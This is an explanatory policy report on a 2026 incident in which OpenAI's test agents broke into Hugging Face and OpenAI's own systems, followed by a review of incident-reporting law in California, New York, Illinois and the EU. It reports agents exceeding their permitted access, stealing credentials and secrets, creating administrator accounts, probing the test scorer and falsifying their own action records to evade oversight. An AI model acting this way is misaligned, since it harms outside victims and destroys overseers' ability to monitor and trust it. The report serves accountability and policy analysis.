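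OpenAI published its technical report and the shorter summary on 26 August. The report says that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but the summary is more critical and says they "should have". The decision of 27 June appears in the body of the report, but not in its table of key events or in the summary's 16-step timeline. Axios reported the general point the same day in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

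OpenAI has since changed its escalation rules. Automated monitors that read the models' written reasoning now page staff about dangerous behaviour. For the most severe alerts, responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company says this monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

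The rule on pausing is probably more important than the monitors. On 27 June the alarm worked and the responders understood much of what they saw, but they let the run continue. The new rule makes a genuine alert a reason to stop, but this helps only if the system ranks the alert among the most severe. A network scan during a hacking test might not have qualified.

### Hugging Face's notice and OpenAI's recognition

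Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran their own commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took credentials for several of its internal services and copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, using AI tools that sort through its security records.

Hugging Face published a notice, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), on 16 July, three days after the attack ended. The company told users that the intruder had reached some internal datasets and credentials, and recommended that they replace their access tokens as a precaution. It had informed law enforcement and was still assessing whether any partners or customers were affected. It promised to contact any who were directly. This was faster than in the Mixpanel breach, when OpenAI's users waited 17 days for a warning.

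Hugging Face also wrote that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the attack, and that it did not know which model they ran on. It suggested either a commercial model whose restrictions somebody had bypassed or a freely available model that had none. Both guesses were understandable but wrong, and the mistake affected whom Hugging Face could warn. It suspected criminals, so it called the police. If it had suspected a lab's internal test, it could have asked the labs to check.

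The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the intruder had reached any of OpenAI's data. Two days later, on 19 July, a monitoring alert about unusual activity in OpenAI's research network led the company to investigate its agents. At that point, nothing connected the alert with Hugging Face.

On 20 July responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and told Hugging Face. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials while responding to an attack on its systems. Its investigation had also turned up the name of an OpenAI server. According to Willison (2026) in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, a software developer's reconstruction of events from a talk by OpenAI, OpenAI discovered that it was responsible by asking Hugging Face to cancel credentials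 that Hugging Face had already cancelled.

It is not known when Hugging Face found the server name, or whether it recognised the name as OpenAI's. If it had the name on 17 July, the two companies might have made the connection three days earlier by comparing technical evidence. But a customer calling about its own data has no particular reason to provide a list of its servers.

OpenAI announced its part in the attack on 21 July, the day after it recognised the connection. By contrast, it had kept a 2023 intrusion from the public for more than a year. OpenAI (2026) said in the announcement that it was sharing preliminary findings to help defenders understand what models could now do. It also had much less choice than in 2023, because the victim was another company, Hugging Face, which had already gone public and informed the police. Hugging Face had also found OpenAI's server name in its evidence,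 so it could have identified OpenAI even if OpenAI had said nothing.

Inside OpenAI, teams reported regularly to the executives during the response. By 21 July the company was also briefing its Safety and Security Committee, a board committee that oversees its safety practices. There is less evidence about when the rest of the staff heard about the incident.

The first announcement did not mention the warnings of May and June. It also described the more capable of the two models involved as "pre-release", which suggested that it would be released. A week later, OpenAI clarified that the model was a research prototype it had never intended to release.

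The same update disclosed that the agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the incident, and a few more accounts during other tests. OpenAI said it would keep notifying the services' owners directly, but it didn't name them. Anyone who used one of those services therefore depended on its owner to pass the news on. The later technical report identified one of the companies, the cloud provider Modal. The agents had taken over an application belonging to one of Modal's customers, but Modal confirmed that its own platform had not been compromised. The report calls another service only "Organization 1".

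### The breach of OpenAI's own systems

OpenAI was also a victim. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, its monitoring tool raised the alert that started the investigation. At 14:43, agents read 956 secrets from the service where OpenAI stores passwords, keys and other credentials for its internal systems. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37.

The agents therefore reached the secrets two hours and forty minutes after the alarm, and almost three more hours passed before anyone began to shut the agents down. The alarm went off at about five on a Sunday morning in San Francisco, which may explain part of the delay. The secrets included credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alarm. In the first hours of 20 July, responders also removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created.

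OpenAI disclosed this breach in stages. Its announcement of 21 July mentioned that agents had moved through its research environment on their way to the internet, but not what they had done there on 19 July. OpenAI described the compromise of its own infrastructure on 5 August, in a talk at Black Hat, a security conference, and the video went online the next day. The figure of 956 became public on 26 August, 38 days after the agents read the secrets, in a table of events at the end of the technical report. The summary for general readers mentions only that agents "reached cloud secrets".

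There is a reasonable case for waiting. A lab that describes stolen credentials before replacing them gives other intruders a reason to look for copies. OpenAI said that the incident had not affected customer data or its products, so no outsiders obviously needed to protect themselves. OpenAI could also shut down the agents and read most of what they had done, which is rarely possible with a human hacker.

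But the company could not be sure that everything had stayed inside. The agents had earlier moved stolen material to outside services, and on 19 July they created connections that may have exposed a limited part of OpenAI's internal infrastructure to the internet. By 5 August OpenAI was willing to discuss the breach at a conference. It might not have had a full count of the secrets by then, but it could have included the basic fact in the written updates it was already adding to its first announcement.

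Some of those updates were also narrower than they may have seemed. On 28 July OpenAI wrote that no models planned for upcoming release had been involved in exploiting Hugging Face. According to the technical report, one of the models that attacked OpenAI's own systems on 19 July belonged to the same family as Astra, which OpenAI was preparing to release. OpenAI stressed that the attacking model was a distinct model with different training, and that the company did not intend to release it. The earlier statement was accurate about Hugging Face, but it would have given too much reassurance to readers who wanted to know whether a model related to the next product had caused problems.

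### What the outside reviewers added

OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the agents' behaviour. METR measures what AI models can do, and Redwood Research studies how to keep them under control. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), also came out on 26 August. It is based on about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning, and on a copy of the message board.

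They found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, and that about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Readers of the earlier public announcement could have thought that only a few agents were involved.

Wijk and colleagues also concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the automated scorer worked, whereas OpenAI had said in July that they were trying to obtain test solutions. Many had found a way to produce the correct answers but wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had got them. OpenAI's summary of 26 August gives a similar account of this mistake, though it still describes looking up solutions online as a primary driver of the incident.

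A third finding is that the agents researched ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and succeeded on a small scale in about 7 per cent of the records that the reviewers evaluated. This limits how far anyone can trust the evidence, because labs rely on such records to investigate their agents.

The reviewers could say little about who at OpenAI knew what, because the company had excluded its own investigation from their review. They also didn't examine the earlier incidents in training or the later breach of OpenAI's systems. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the review period as 7 to 13 July. The reviewers say that OpenAI formally set it as 26 June to 13 July, although nearly all the records they read dated from 7 July or later. The 27 June alert fell within the formal period, but the staff's decision to let the run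 continue was outside the review's scope, and everything the public knows about that decision comes from OpenAI.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the reviewers' text, except for a general description of the scope and terms of their work. It limited them to thirty quotations from the agents' reasoning, though their private report to the company had included more than a hundred. The reviewers said OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they marked it. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth an estimated $400,000.

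Wijk and colleagues also wrote that they had been aware that a harsh report might discourage labs from inviting outsiders in again, and that this had influenced some decisions during drafting and editing. They stood by their conclusions. The admission makes the report more credible in one way, since few reviewers would volunteer it, but it also means that a mild tone does not necessarily show that the reviewers were satisfied.

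Their access improved as they worked. OpenAI first planned for them to spend two days on its premises at the end of July, then invited them back twice in August after they raised questions about the data. They spent six days there in all, which was still little time for so much material. They relied heavily on AI agents to read it, though they described the agents as often unreliable.

### What prompted the other disclosures

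Other labs soon reported that during tests their own models had accessed systems they should not have, and OpenAI found more such incidents involving its models.

| Whose models, and where | Whom the lab told, and when | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, at Hugging Face | Hugging Face on 20 July, the public on 21 July | An internal alert and the victim's public notice |
| Anthropic, at three organisations | The public on 30 July | OpenAI's disclosure |
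| Meta | The public in August | Unclear, but two rivals had already disclosed incidents |
| OpenAI, at a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer | The Australian government on 10 September | OpenAI's discovery of the access in August |
| Google | The public in September | A press report |

Anthropic found its three victims only after a rival's disclosure prompted it to search about 141,000 test runs. Staff are unlikely to come across such a rare case by chance.

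Google confirmed its May incident more than three months after it happened. The company may have known from the start and chosen not to disclose it, or its monitoring may have missed the incident until a reporter asked. A lab that only confirms a press report may also tell the public less than it would in its own announcement, because it can limit itself to the facts the journalist already has.

In the Medicare case, the access occurred on 18 June, while OpenAI's staff were seeing other signs of trouble. The Australian government heard about it 84 days later. OpenAI did not learn of the access until August, and then took between 10 and 40 days to tell the government. It had told Hugging Face on the same day that it recognised the connection.

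One explanation is that Hugging Face already knew about its intrusion and was waiting to learn who was responsible. A victim that has not noticed an intrusion puts no pressure on the lab, but it needs the warning more because it has not begun to protect itself. OpenAI may also have needed time to confirm what its agents had done in Australia, and it was reviewing many other cases that summer. Those would be better reasons to word the first message cautiously than to delay it.

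OpenAI published a framework for disclosing such incidents on 16 September, six days after it notified the Australian government. The company said it would put transparency first even when the importance of a case was still in doubt, according to 24 Chasa's *Аризона разследва OpenAI заради опасения от атаки на техни ботове срещу банки*. CBS News' *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data* reported that the company disclosed later that month that its agents had accessed data on some US government websites.

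The public has probably heard about only a minority of OpenAI's cases. In November California sued the company, citing at least 80 cyber incidents. According to Inc. Russia, the state claims that OpenAI had notified dozens of organisations of intrusions by its agents. It also claims that some of these intrusions involved employees' personal data and that most had not been public. The complaint also mentions incidents involving the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, and RubyGems, a service that distributes free software packages.

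These are allegations, and the number depends on what California counts as an incident. An agent opening one exposed account is much less serious than the attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI said in July that it had found nothing else of that severity or scale. But if the state is right about the notifications, OpenAI was telling many victims, who could then respond, while the public knew of only a few cases. Other organisations could not learn from the other cases.

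### The official inquiries

On 9 September Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican who chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, opened an investigation into OpenAI with a letter to its chief executive, Sam Altman. He asked 16 questions and demanded documents on how the company had handled rogue behaviour by its agents, with answers due by 1 October. He called the decision to continue testing "reckless", according to CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*.

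This letter came closer to the central issue than the 2024 letter, in which senators did not ask why OpenAI had kept the 2023 intrusion from the public. Hawley accused the company of knowing about its agents' rogue behaviour and letting the tests continue anyway. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* notes that the outside reviewers had not determined when OpenAI learned of the behaviour.

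OpenAI's own report partly supports him. The on-call staff knew on 27 June that agents were using an unauthorised message board, but let the run continue. The report also suggests that more senior people did not know. Hawley's documents could show whether that is true, because messages between the on-call staff and their managers would show who had been told.

Hawley also complained that the reviewers could not query the internal model involved in 95 per cent of the attack activity, and that OpenAI had redacted important details about it. It is unclear whether OpenAI answered him by the deadline, and he has not yet published any findings from his investigation.

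Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, separately asked Altman to give federal cybersecurity agencies immediate access to the information needed to assess the risks of OpenAI's models. A spokesperson responded to both senators by pointing to the company's investigation and the detailed report it had published, according to Business Standard's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026). The report could not resolve Hawley's complaint because he was asking for information that OpenAI had left out of it.

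California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed the state's lawsuit against OpenAI on 16 November. California found that the Hugging Face incident was not reportable under SB 53, its law on frontier AI, and Bonta is relying on unfair-competition law instead. He accuses OpenAI of running dangerous tests without adequate protection and of misleading consumers about the reliability of its technology. He wants the court to order the company to change how it tests its models.

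OpenAI denies systematically neglecting safety. It says it investigated the Hugging Face incident thoroughly, and that the suit singles out one company for a problem that all the large developers share. The disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and Google support the second point, though they do not show that every lab handled its warnings equally well. If the case goes ahead, the state may obtain internal records that neither the reviewers nor the public have seen.

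Two days after the California suit, Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, said her state had opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI and other AI companies. The investigation concerns what she called the "apparent infiltration of banks by rogue AI" agents, according to Claims Journal's *Arizona Investigating OpenAI, Others Over Possible Rogue Agents* (2026). Investigators are trying to establish whether violations of Arizona law are continuing, and they might not bring charges. Mayes confirmed that her office had contacted banks in Arizona but declined to name them or the other AI companies. The banks' customers therefore know that agents may have entered some banks, but not whether theirs was one of them.

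## Incident-reporting duties in AI laws

At least four laws require developers of the most capable AI models to report serious incidents to a government. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, was the first in the United States. New York and Illinois have since passed their own, and the European Union's AI Act includes a similar requirement. The laws set different deadlines and, more importantly, define incidents differently. California's definition is so narrow that state officials decided it did not cover the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

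### Reporting under SB 53

SB 53 applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a legislative analysis, lists incident reports among the duties of every frontier developer, whatever its revenue. Some other duties, such as publishing a safety framework, fall only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. CalMatters, a Californian news organisation, wrote that the law targets only companies of that size, which is wrong for incident reports.

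SB 53 does not cover suppliers unless they train frontier models themselves. Mercor therefore had no duty under the law to report its breach, and neither did the evaluation company through which outsiders gained access to Claude Mythos Preview.

A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it, according to the enacted text reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack. The committee's synopsis instead counts the 15 days from the incident itself. Because the deadline runs from discovery, a lab with poor monitoring can take months to notice an incident and still report on time. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an authority that can act on it, such as the police.

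An incident report includes the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The developer can amend the report later, so it doesn't need to finish its investigation before filing. Members of the public can also report incidents through the portal that Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describes. Cal OES must review reports from developers, but reviewing those from the public is optional.

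Incident reports under SB 53 are exempt from California's public-records law. Cal OES or the attorney general may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies after weighing any risk to trade secrets, public safety, national security or the lab's own cybersecurity. From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must also give the legislature and the governor an anonymised, aggregated summary of the incidents each year. CalMatters points out that the summary will not identify which models were dangerous. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* notes that SB 53, unlike California's law on stolen personal data, does not require the lab to tell the public or the victim.

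The state may also learn of a breach indirectly. Large developers must send Cal OES a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months. A summary written after the summer of 2026 might well mention agents that escaped from a test. But developers make these assessments themselves, and the summaries are also exempt from public-records requests.

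### What counts as a critical safety incident

The committee's analysis gives the definition as legislators had amended it on 5 September 2025, just over three weeks before Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill. Any one of four things is a critical safety incident:

1. "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of" a frontier model's weights, if it "results in death or bodily injury"
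2. "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk"
3. "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury"
4. a model's use of "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to defeat its controls or monitoring, "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk"

Only the first limb covers theft of weights, and only when the theft results in death or injury. If a foreign government copied the weights of a lab's best model, the lab would owe California no report under that limb until it learned that someone had died or been hurt as a result. It might never learn this, because a stolen model running on the thief's own computers sends no logs back to the lab. Its staff could read about an attack in the news without knowing that their model had been used in it. Even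 if they made the connection, the state would hear of the theft too late to do much about it.

The second limb is very hard to meet. A catastrophic risk is a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded its developer's or user's control. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage, so the theft of a lab's most valuable secrets would not qualify even if it cut the lab's market value by billions of dollars.

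SB 53 would not have required a report on the 2023 hack of OpenAI's forum, the break-ins by Hacktron and Cathedral, or the alleged recordings at OpenAI, because none of them hurt anyone.

According to the committee, legislators made several changes to the bill to meet opponents' concerns, including limiting some categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm". They also removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Anthropic supported the bill, but two industry bodies, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, still opposed it.

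When he signed the law, the Governor of California (2025) said the attorney general would enforce the penalty. A company at the $500 million revenue threshold takes in more than $1 million in an average day, so a large lab will hardly worry about the fine, though it might worry about the embarrassment of being the first to break the law.

An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, would have covered more. It would have required developers to report incidents, including the theft or escape of a model's weights, within 72 hours if they demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

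### The Hugging Face attack and SB 53

On 10 August 2026 the Assembly's privacy committee held a hearing on the attack. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, testified that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

This is clearly right for the first three limbs, since the agents took no weights, killed and injured nobody, and did nothing like $1 billion of damage. The fourth limb, on deception, is harder. It is the only limb that excludes safety tests, and it excludes only those designed to elicit deception of the developer. OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking, so KQED was too broad in writing that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

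Some of the agents deceived OpenAI by falsifying records of their own actions. The outside reviewers published this finding on 26 August, 16 days after Snow's testimony. OpenAI may have told the state privately before then, but Snow's conclusion does not necessarily account for the best public evidence against it.

Finally, the deception must show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Cal OES could reasonably say that agents trying to learn how a test was scored were nowhere near killing 50 people. But agents that tamper with their records while breaking into another company show behaviour that would make a dangerous model hard to stop. The Institute for Law & AI considers it "far from clear" whether the state laws required a report of the breach. That is a sounder answer than a flat no, although the state's reading is defensible.

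The developer applies this test first. If it decides that an incident does not meet it, it files no report for Cal OES to review. The office considered the Hugging Face attack only because both companies had made it public. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee, told the hearing it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Because the reports are confidential, outsiders can't tell whether labs are ignoring the law or have had nothing to report.

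A duty to report would have changed little after the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI told the victim and the public well within 15 days of recognising its part. A spokesperson also told Bloomberg that the company had been in contact with law enforcement and other authorities. The duty would matter more for incidents that labs don't disclose voluntarily. In September, Reuters connected OpenAI's agents with the hijacking of a German website in May, which the company had not disclosed. Mission Local notes that SB 53 did not cover that incident either.

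State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, changed his emphasis over the summer. In July he told KQED that he still considered SB 53 strong but that the work was not finished. In September he told Mission Local that the attack "would have been covered by SB 1047". He is probably right, since that bill's list of reportable incidents also included a model acting autonomously against its user's wishes. But OpenAI could still have argued that the attack did not increase the risk of a critical harm, which SB 1047 defined in terms of mass casualties or very large losses.

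### Attempts to amend SB 53

On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive called for a law requiring AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents. On 21 August, OpenAI became the first major lab to ask California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI had strongly opposed SB 1047 and supported SB 53 only after Governor Newsom signed it.

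Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI wanted developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for "potential serious incidents", which it defined as conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who has often criticised the company, welcomed the request. He said the idea that a model can be dangerous before its release is still new to policymakers.

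OpenAI's definition closely fits the Hugging Face attack. It would exclude what the agents did a few days later, when they read secrets from OpenAI's own systems, because no third party was involved. It would also exclude any theft by a human intruder, including theft of model weights. OpenAI separately asked for stronger protection against models that bypass a lab's internal controls, but the published wording concerns security measures and monitoring and does not explicitly call for a duty to report to the state.

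The request came in the last days of the legislative session, and legislators did not act on it. On 18 November Newsom released a report, drawn up with four outside experts, that made much broader recommendations. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists among them wider incident reporting, mandatory safety standards and a power to order a dangerous model shut down. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents would fall from 15 days to 48 hours.

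The shorter deadline would achieve little on its own, though it has attracted more attention than the definition, because labs would only have to report the same very rare incidents sooner. The attack on Hugging Face would still not be reportable if Cal OES kept to its reading, and a theft of weights that hurt nobody certainly would not be.

Newsom said on 23 November that his administration had drafted legislation and that he wanted it passed within 30 days, before he leaves office (Saxena, *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*). His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to put "full incident reporting" into law. None of this was law by 4 December, when Wiblin discussed the plan in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*. The legislature was due to return three days later. Wiblin thinks the plan has good prospects because Democrats hold more than two-thirds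 of the seats in both houses and largely agree with the governor, though he thinks companies might challenge it in court.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would rewrite much of it to match California's wording, which they have since done. The rewritten law still gives large developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. According to Hochul's announcement, the 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, so a lab that investigates slowly gains time in New York too.

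The reports go to the state, where a new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers and publish annual reports. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

Matching California's law may have narrowed New York's reporting duty. The version New York's legislature passed in June 2025 counted the theft of a model's weights as a safety incident if the theft was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The law now uses California's term, "critical safety incident". If it also follows California's definition, a theft that hurts nobody does not have to be reported in either state, so the 72-hour deadline does not apply.

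Illinois has passed a third law, SB 315, which also requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents. The Next Web describes the requirements in the New York and Illinois laws, which OpenAI backed, as stronger than California's. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three laws by the American Enterprise Institute think tank, finds that they all rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

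A lab that does business in all three states will probably follow the shortest deadline. Once it has reported to New York on the third day, it gains little by waiting until the fifteenth to report to California, and officials in the two states may well talk to each other.

### The European Union

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act covers providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Providers must document serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. They must also adequately protect the model and its physical infrastructure, so a lab with weak security can violate Article 55 even if no one has broken in.

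The Act doesn't define "undue delay" in days, but a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets deadlines for companies that sign it. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), signatories must send a first report within two to 15 days, depending on severity, then updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The deadline for the first report is two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

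The five-day category expressly includes the copying of a model's weights, whether by an intruder or by the model itself, even if nobody is hurt. The five days run from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model led to the breach is enough to require a report. This is much closer than SB 53 to what a government would need to respond to a theft soon after it happens.

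| What happens | California's SB 53 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| An intruder copies a model's weights | Reportable only if it results in death or bodily injury | Report within 5 days |
| A lab's agents break into another company | Not reportable in the Hugging Face case, according to Cal OES | Report within 5 days if the breach is serious and the Act covers the model |
| An intruder reads staff discussions about a model's design | Not reportable | Probably not reportable, because the model itself played no part |
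| A lab loses control of a model and someone dies | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if more people are in imminent danger | Report within 10 days |

The Code also requires fuller reports than SB 53 does, covering the timeline, the harm, the people affected, the chain of events, the model's role, the root cause and the company's response. Unlike SB 53's incident rules, it also requires signatories to look for incidents they might have missed, by following press reports, research and incident databases, and by giving users and third parties a way to report incidents.

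The second row of the table needs qualifying, because the Act's duties apply only to models that a company places on the EU market. Most of the activity in the attack on Hugging Face came from a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, which the duties may not cover. A released model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part, which strengthens the case for a report. It is unclear whether OpenAI filed one.

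OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the Code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the incident rules. Meta refused to sign. It still has to comply with Article 55 if its models qualify, but without the Code's fixed deadlines it has more room to argue about what counts as undue delay.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Code is voluntary, so missing one of its deadlines is not in itself an offence, but a company that had promised a report within five days would struggle to defend a report sent after 30.

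The public has no better access to these reports in Europe than in California. Companies send them to officials, and neither Article 55 nor the Code requires companies to publish them.

### Federal proposals

The US government has no comparable law, though it has started asking for reports. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department's real website in May and August, after a practice version of the form failed to load. The department processed none of them. Anthropic itself had told the government, according to Hoefer (2026) in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*.

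The White House's new Super Intelligence Force responded that developers must disclose incidents immediately. At its first formal meeting, it put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a process for labs to report breaches and hacks to federal officials. The next day, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for responding to incidents during training. Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law, so it isn't clear what the administration could do to a lab that didn't disclose an incident.

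Two members of the House of Representatives, Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, proposed the FRONTIER Act in July. It would turn California's and New York's rules, including incident reporting, into federal law. The first version would have permanently overridden the states and given enforcement to a new under secretary at the Commerce Department. The newsletter writer thezvi objected that nobody else could enforce the law if this official had no interest in doing so (*AI #179 Part 2*). *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Trahan's updated version, published in November, sets a federal floor instead. A floor normally leaves states free to go further.

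A federal rule could still reduce what labs report to California. SB 53 lets Cal OES recognise a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute for the state's reporting rules if the federal standard is at least roughly as strict. The federal standard does not have to require any report to California. A lab that chooses to follow the federal standard instead breaks Californian law if it fails to meet that standard, so even voluntary federal guidance could become binding on it.

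### How wide the trigger should be

SB 53's supporters meant it to produce evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report on the law, describes the dilemma that governments may lock in bad rules if they regulate early but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. Under SB 53, companies are asked to disclose what they know so that later rules can be better. The report concludes that California must make sure the government receives enough information on serious incidents.

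An incident that kills people will become known through hospitals, police and the press, even if the lab doesn't report it. A government learns more from a mandatory report on an incident that nearly caused serious harm, or whose harm has yet to appear, because the lab may be the only one who knows about it. SB 53 requires very few such reports, which is a strong reason to widen its definition of a reportable incident.

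A Cal OES spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Large companies face attempted intrusions constantly, and if they had to report every one, a small state office could miss the important report among hundreds of trivial ones. Writing reports also takes up the time of the engineers who are trying to contain the incident. A collection of reports on weaknesses at the leading labs would also be valuable to attackers, particularly if some of the weaknesses had not yet been fixed.

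These are good arguments against covering every incident, but they don't justify the present threshold. Cal OES could read a short statement on each of the 80 or more incidents in California's lawsuit against OpenAI, and confirmed thefts of a frontier model's weights should be far rarer. A lab could also name the affected system in a first notice and withhold the technical details until it had fixed the flaw.

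Reason Foundation, which favours free markets, defends SB 53 on different grounds in *California's AI law works by staying narrow*. It praises the law for relying on disclosure instead of rigid technical requirements, and for building rules around demonstrated risks. But it also expects incident reports to give policymakers the information they need to refine those rules. That will be difficult if labs don't have to report even an attack by hundreds of agents on another company. Someone who accepts the foundation's case against technical mandates therefore has some reason to want more reporting.

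Others doubt that the duty should apply only to frontier developers. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026), a response to New York's rules, cites University of Toronto work showing that publicly available models running on ordinary local machines could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. Such an attack need not involve a frontier developer, and none may even know about it. SB 53 encourages developers to report incidents with smaller models but does not require it. Matias and Zhang want independent incident reporting for open models and agents. This seems sensible for attacks outside the labs, but it would do little to reveal break-ins at the labs, which outsiders usually cannot see.

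A wider duty could also discourage labs from looking for incidents, because each one they found could bring a report, an inquiry and perhaps a fine. If the reporting deadline begins at discovery, a lab that discovers nothing never has to report. Anthropic found its models' three intrusions only because it chose to search its old test runs. OpenAI's proposal to make monitoring compulsory would help, because a lab could then be at fault for failing to look. Legislators could also set a lower penalty for incidents that a lab finds and reports itself, so that a lab that searches thoroughly is penalized less than one that doesn't look.

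## Data-breach, infrastructure and securities law

A lab that does not have to report a breach to California under SB 53 may still have to disclose it under older laws that also apply to other businesses. Data-breach laws protect people whose personal information is stolen, and securities law protects investors. Congress has also ordered a reporting system for attacks on critical infrastructure, but it has not started yet. Legislators did not write these laws with model weights or research secrets in mind, so some serious thefts fall outside them.

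### California's 30 days

Since 2003, California has required companies to tell residents when their personal data is stolen. Until 2026 the law set no fixed deadline and required notice "in the most expedient time possible and without unreasonable delay", a standard much like that of thirty other states, according to Pillsbury's *California data breach notification requirements*. An amendment, SB 446, took effect on 1 January 2026 and gives companies 30 calendar days from when they discover the breach or are notified of it, according to Data Protection Report's *California tightens data breach notification timelines* (2025).

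A company may take longer if the police need it to wait, or if it still has to determine the scope of the breach and make its systems secure again. The allowance for determining the scope could weaken the deadline considerably, because a lab with poor logs can truthfully say on day 31 that it doesn't yet know whose records the intruder copied.

A company that notifies more than 500 Californians of a data breach must send the attorney general a sample of the notice within 15 calendar days of notifying them, according to LexBlog's *California amends breach notification statute* (2025). The attorney general publishes these samples online, so the public can learn about the breach too.

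The statute has no harm threshold (DWT's *California*, a law firm summary), so a company can't stay silent because it thinks the thief is unlikely to misuse the data. But the statute covers only certain kinds of data, including a person's name combined with a Social Security number, a driver's licence number or medical information, and an e-mail address combined with the password that opens the account. A name and e-mail address alone are not covered, and neither is a salary. Encrypted data is generally exempt unless the thief also has the key.

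This list does not match well with what AI labs store. People type medical histories and identity numbers into chatbots, so stolen conversations may contain protected data that the lab never asked for. The lab might have to search the conversations to find out whom it must notify. The list does not include the lab's own research notes, code or model weights.

### The GDPR's 72 hours

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects any information about an identifiable person, including an e-mail address or a salary. It also applies to labs outside Europe that offer services to people there. Unauthorised access to this data counts as a breach even if the intruder copies nothing.

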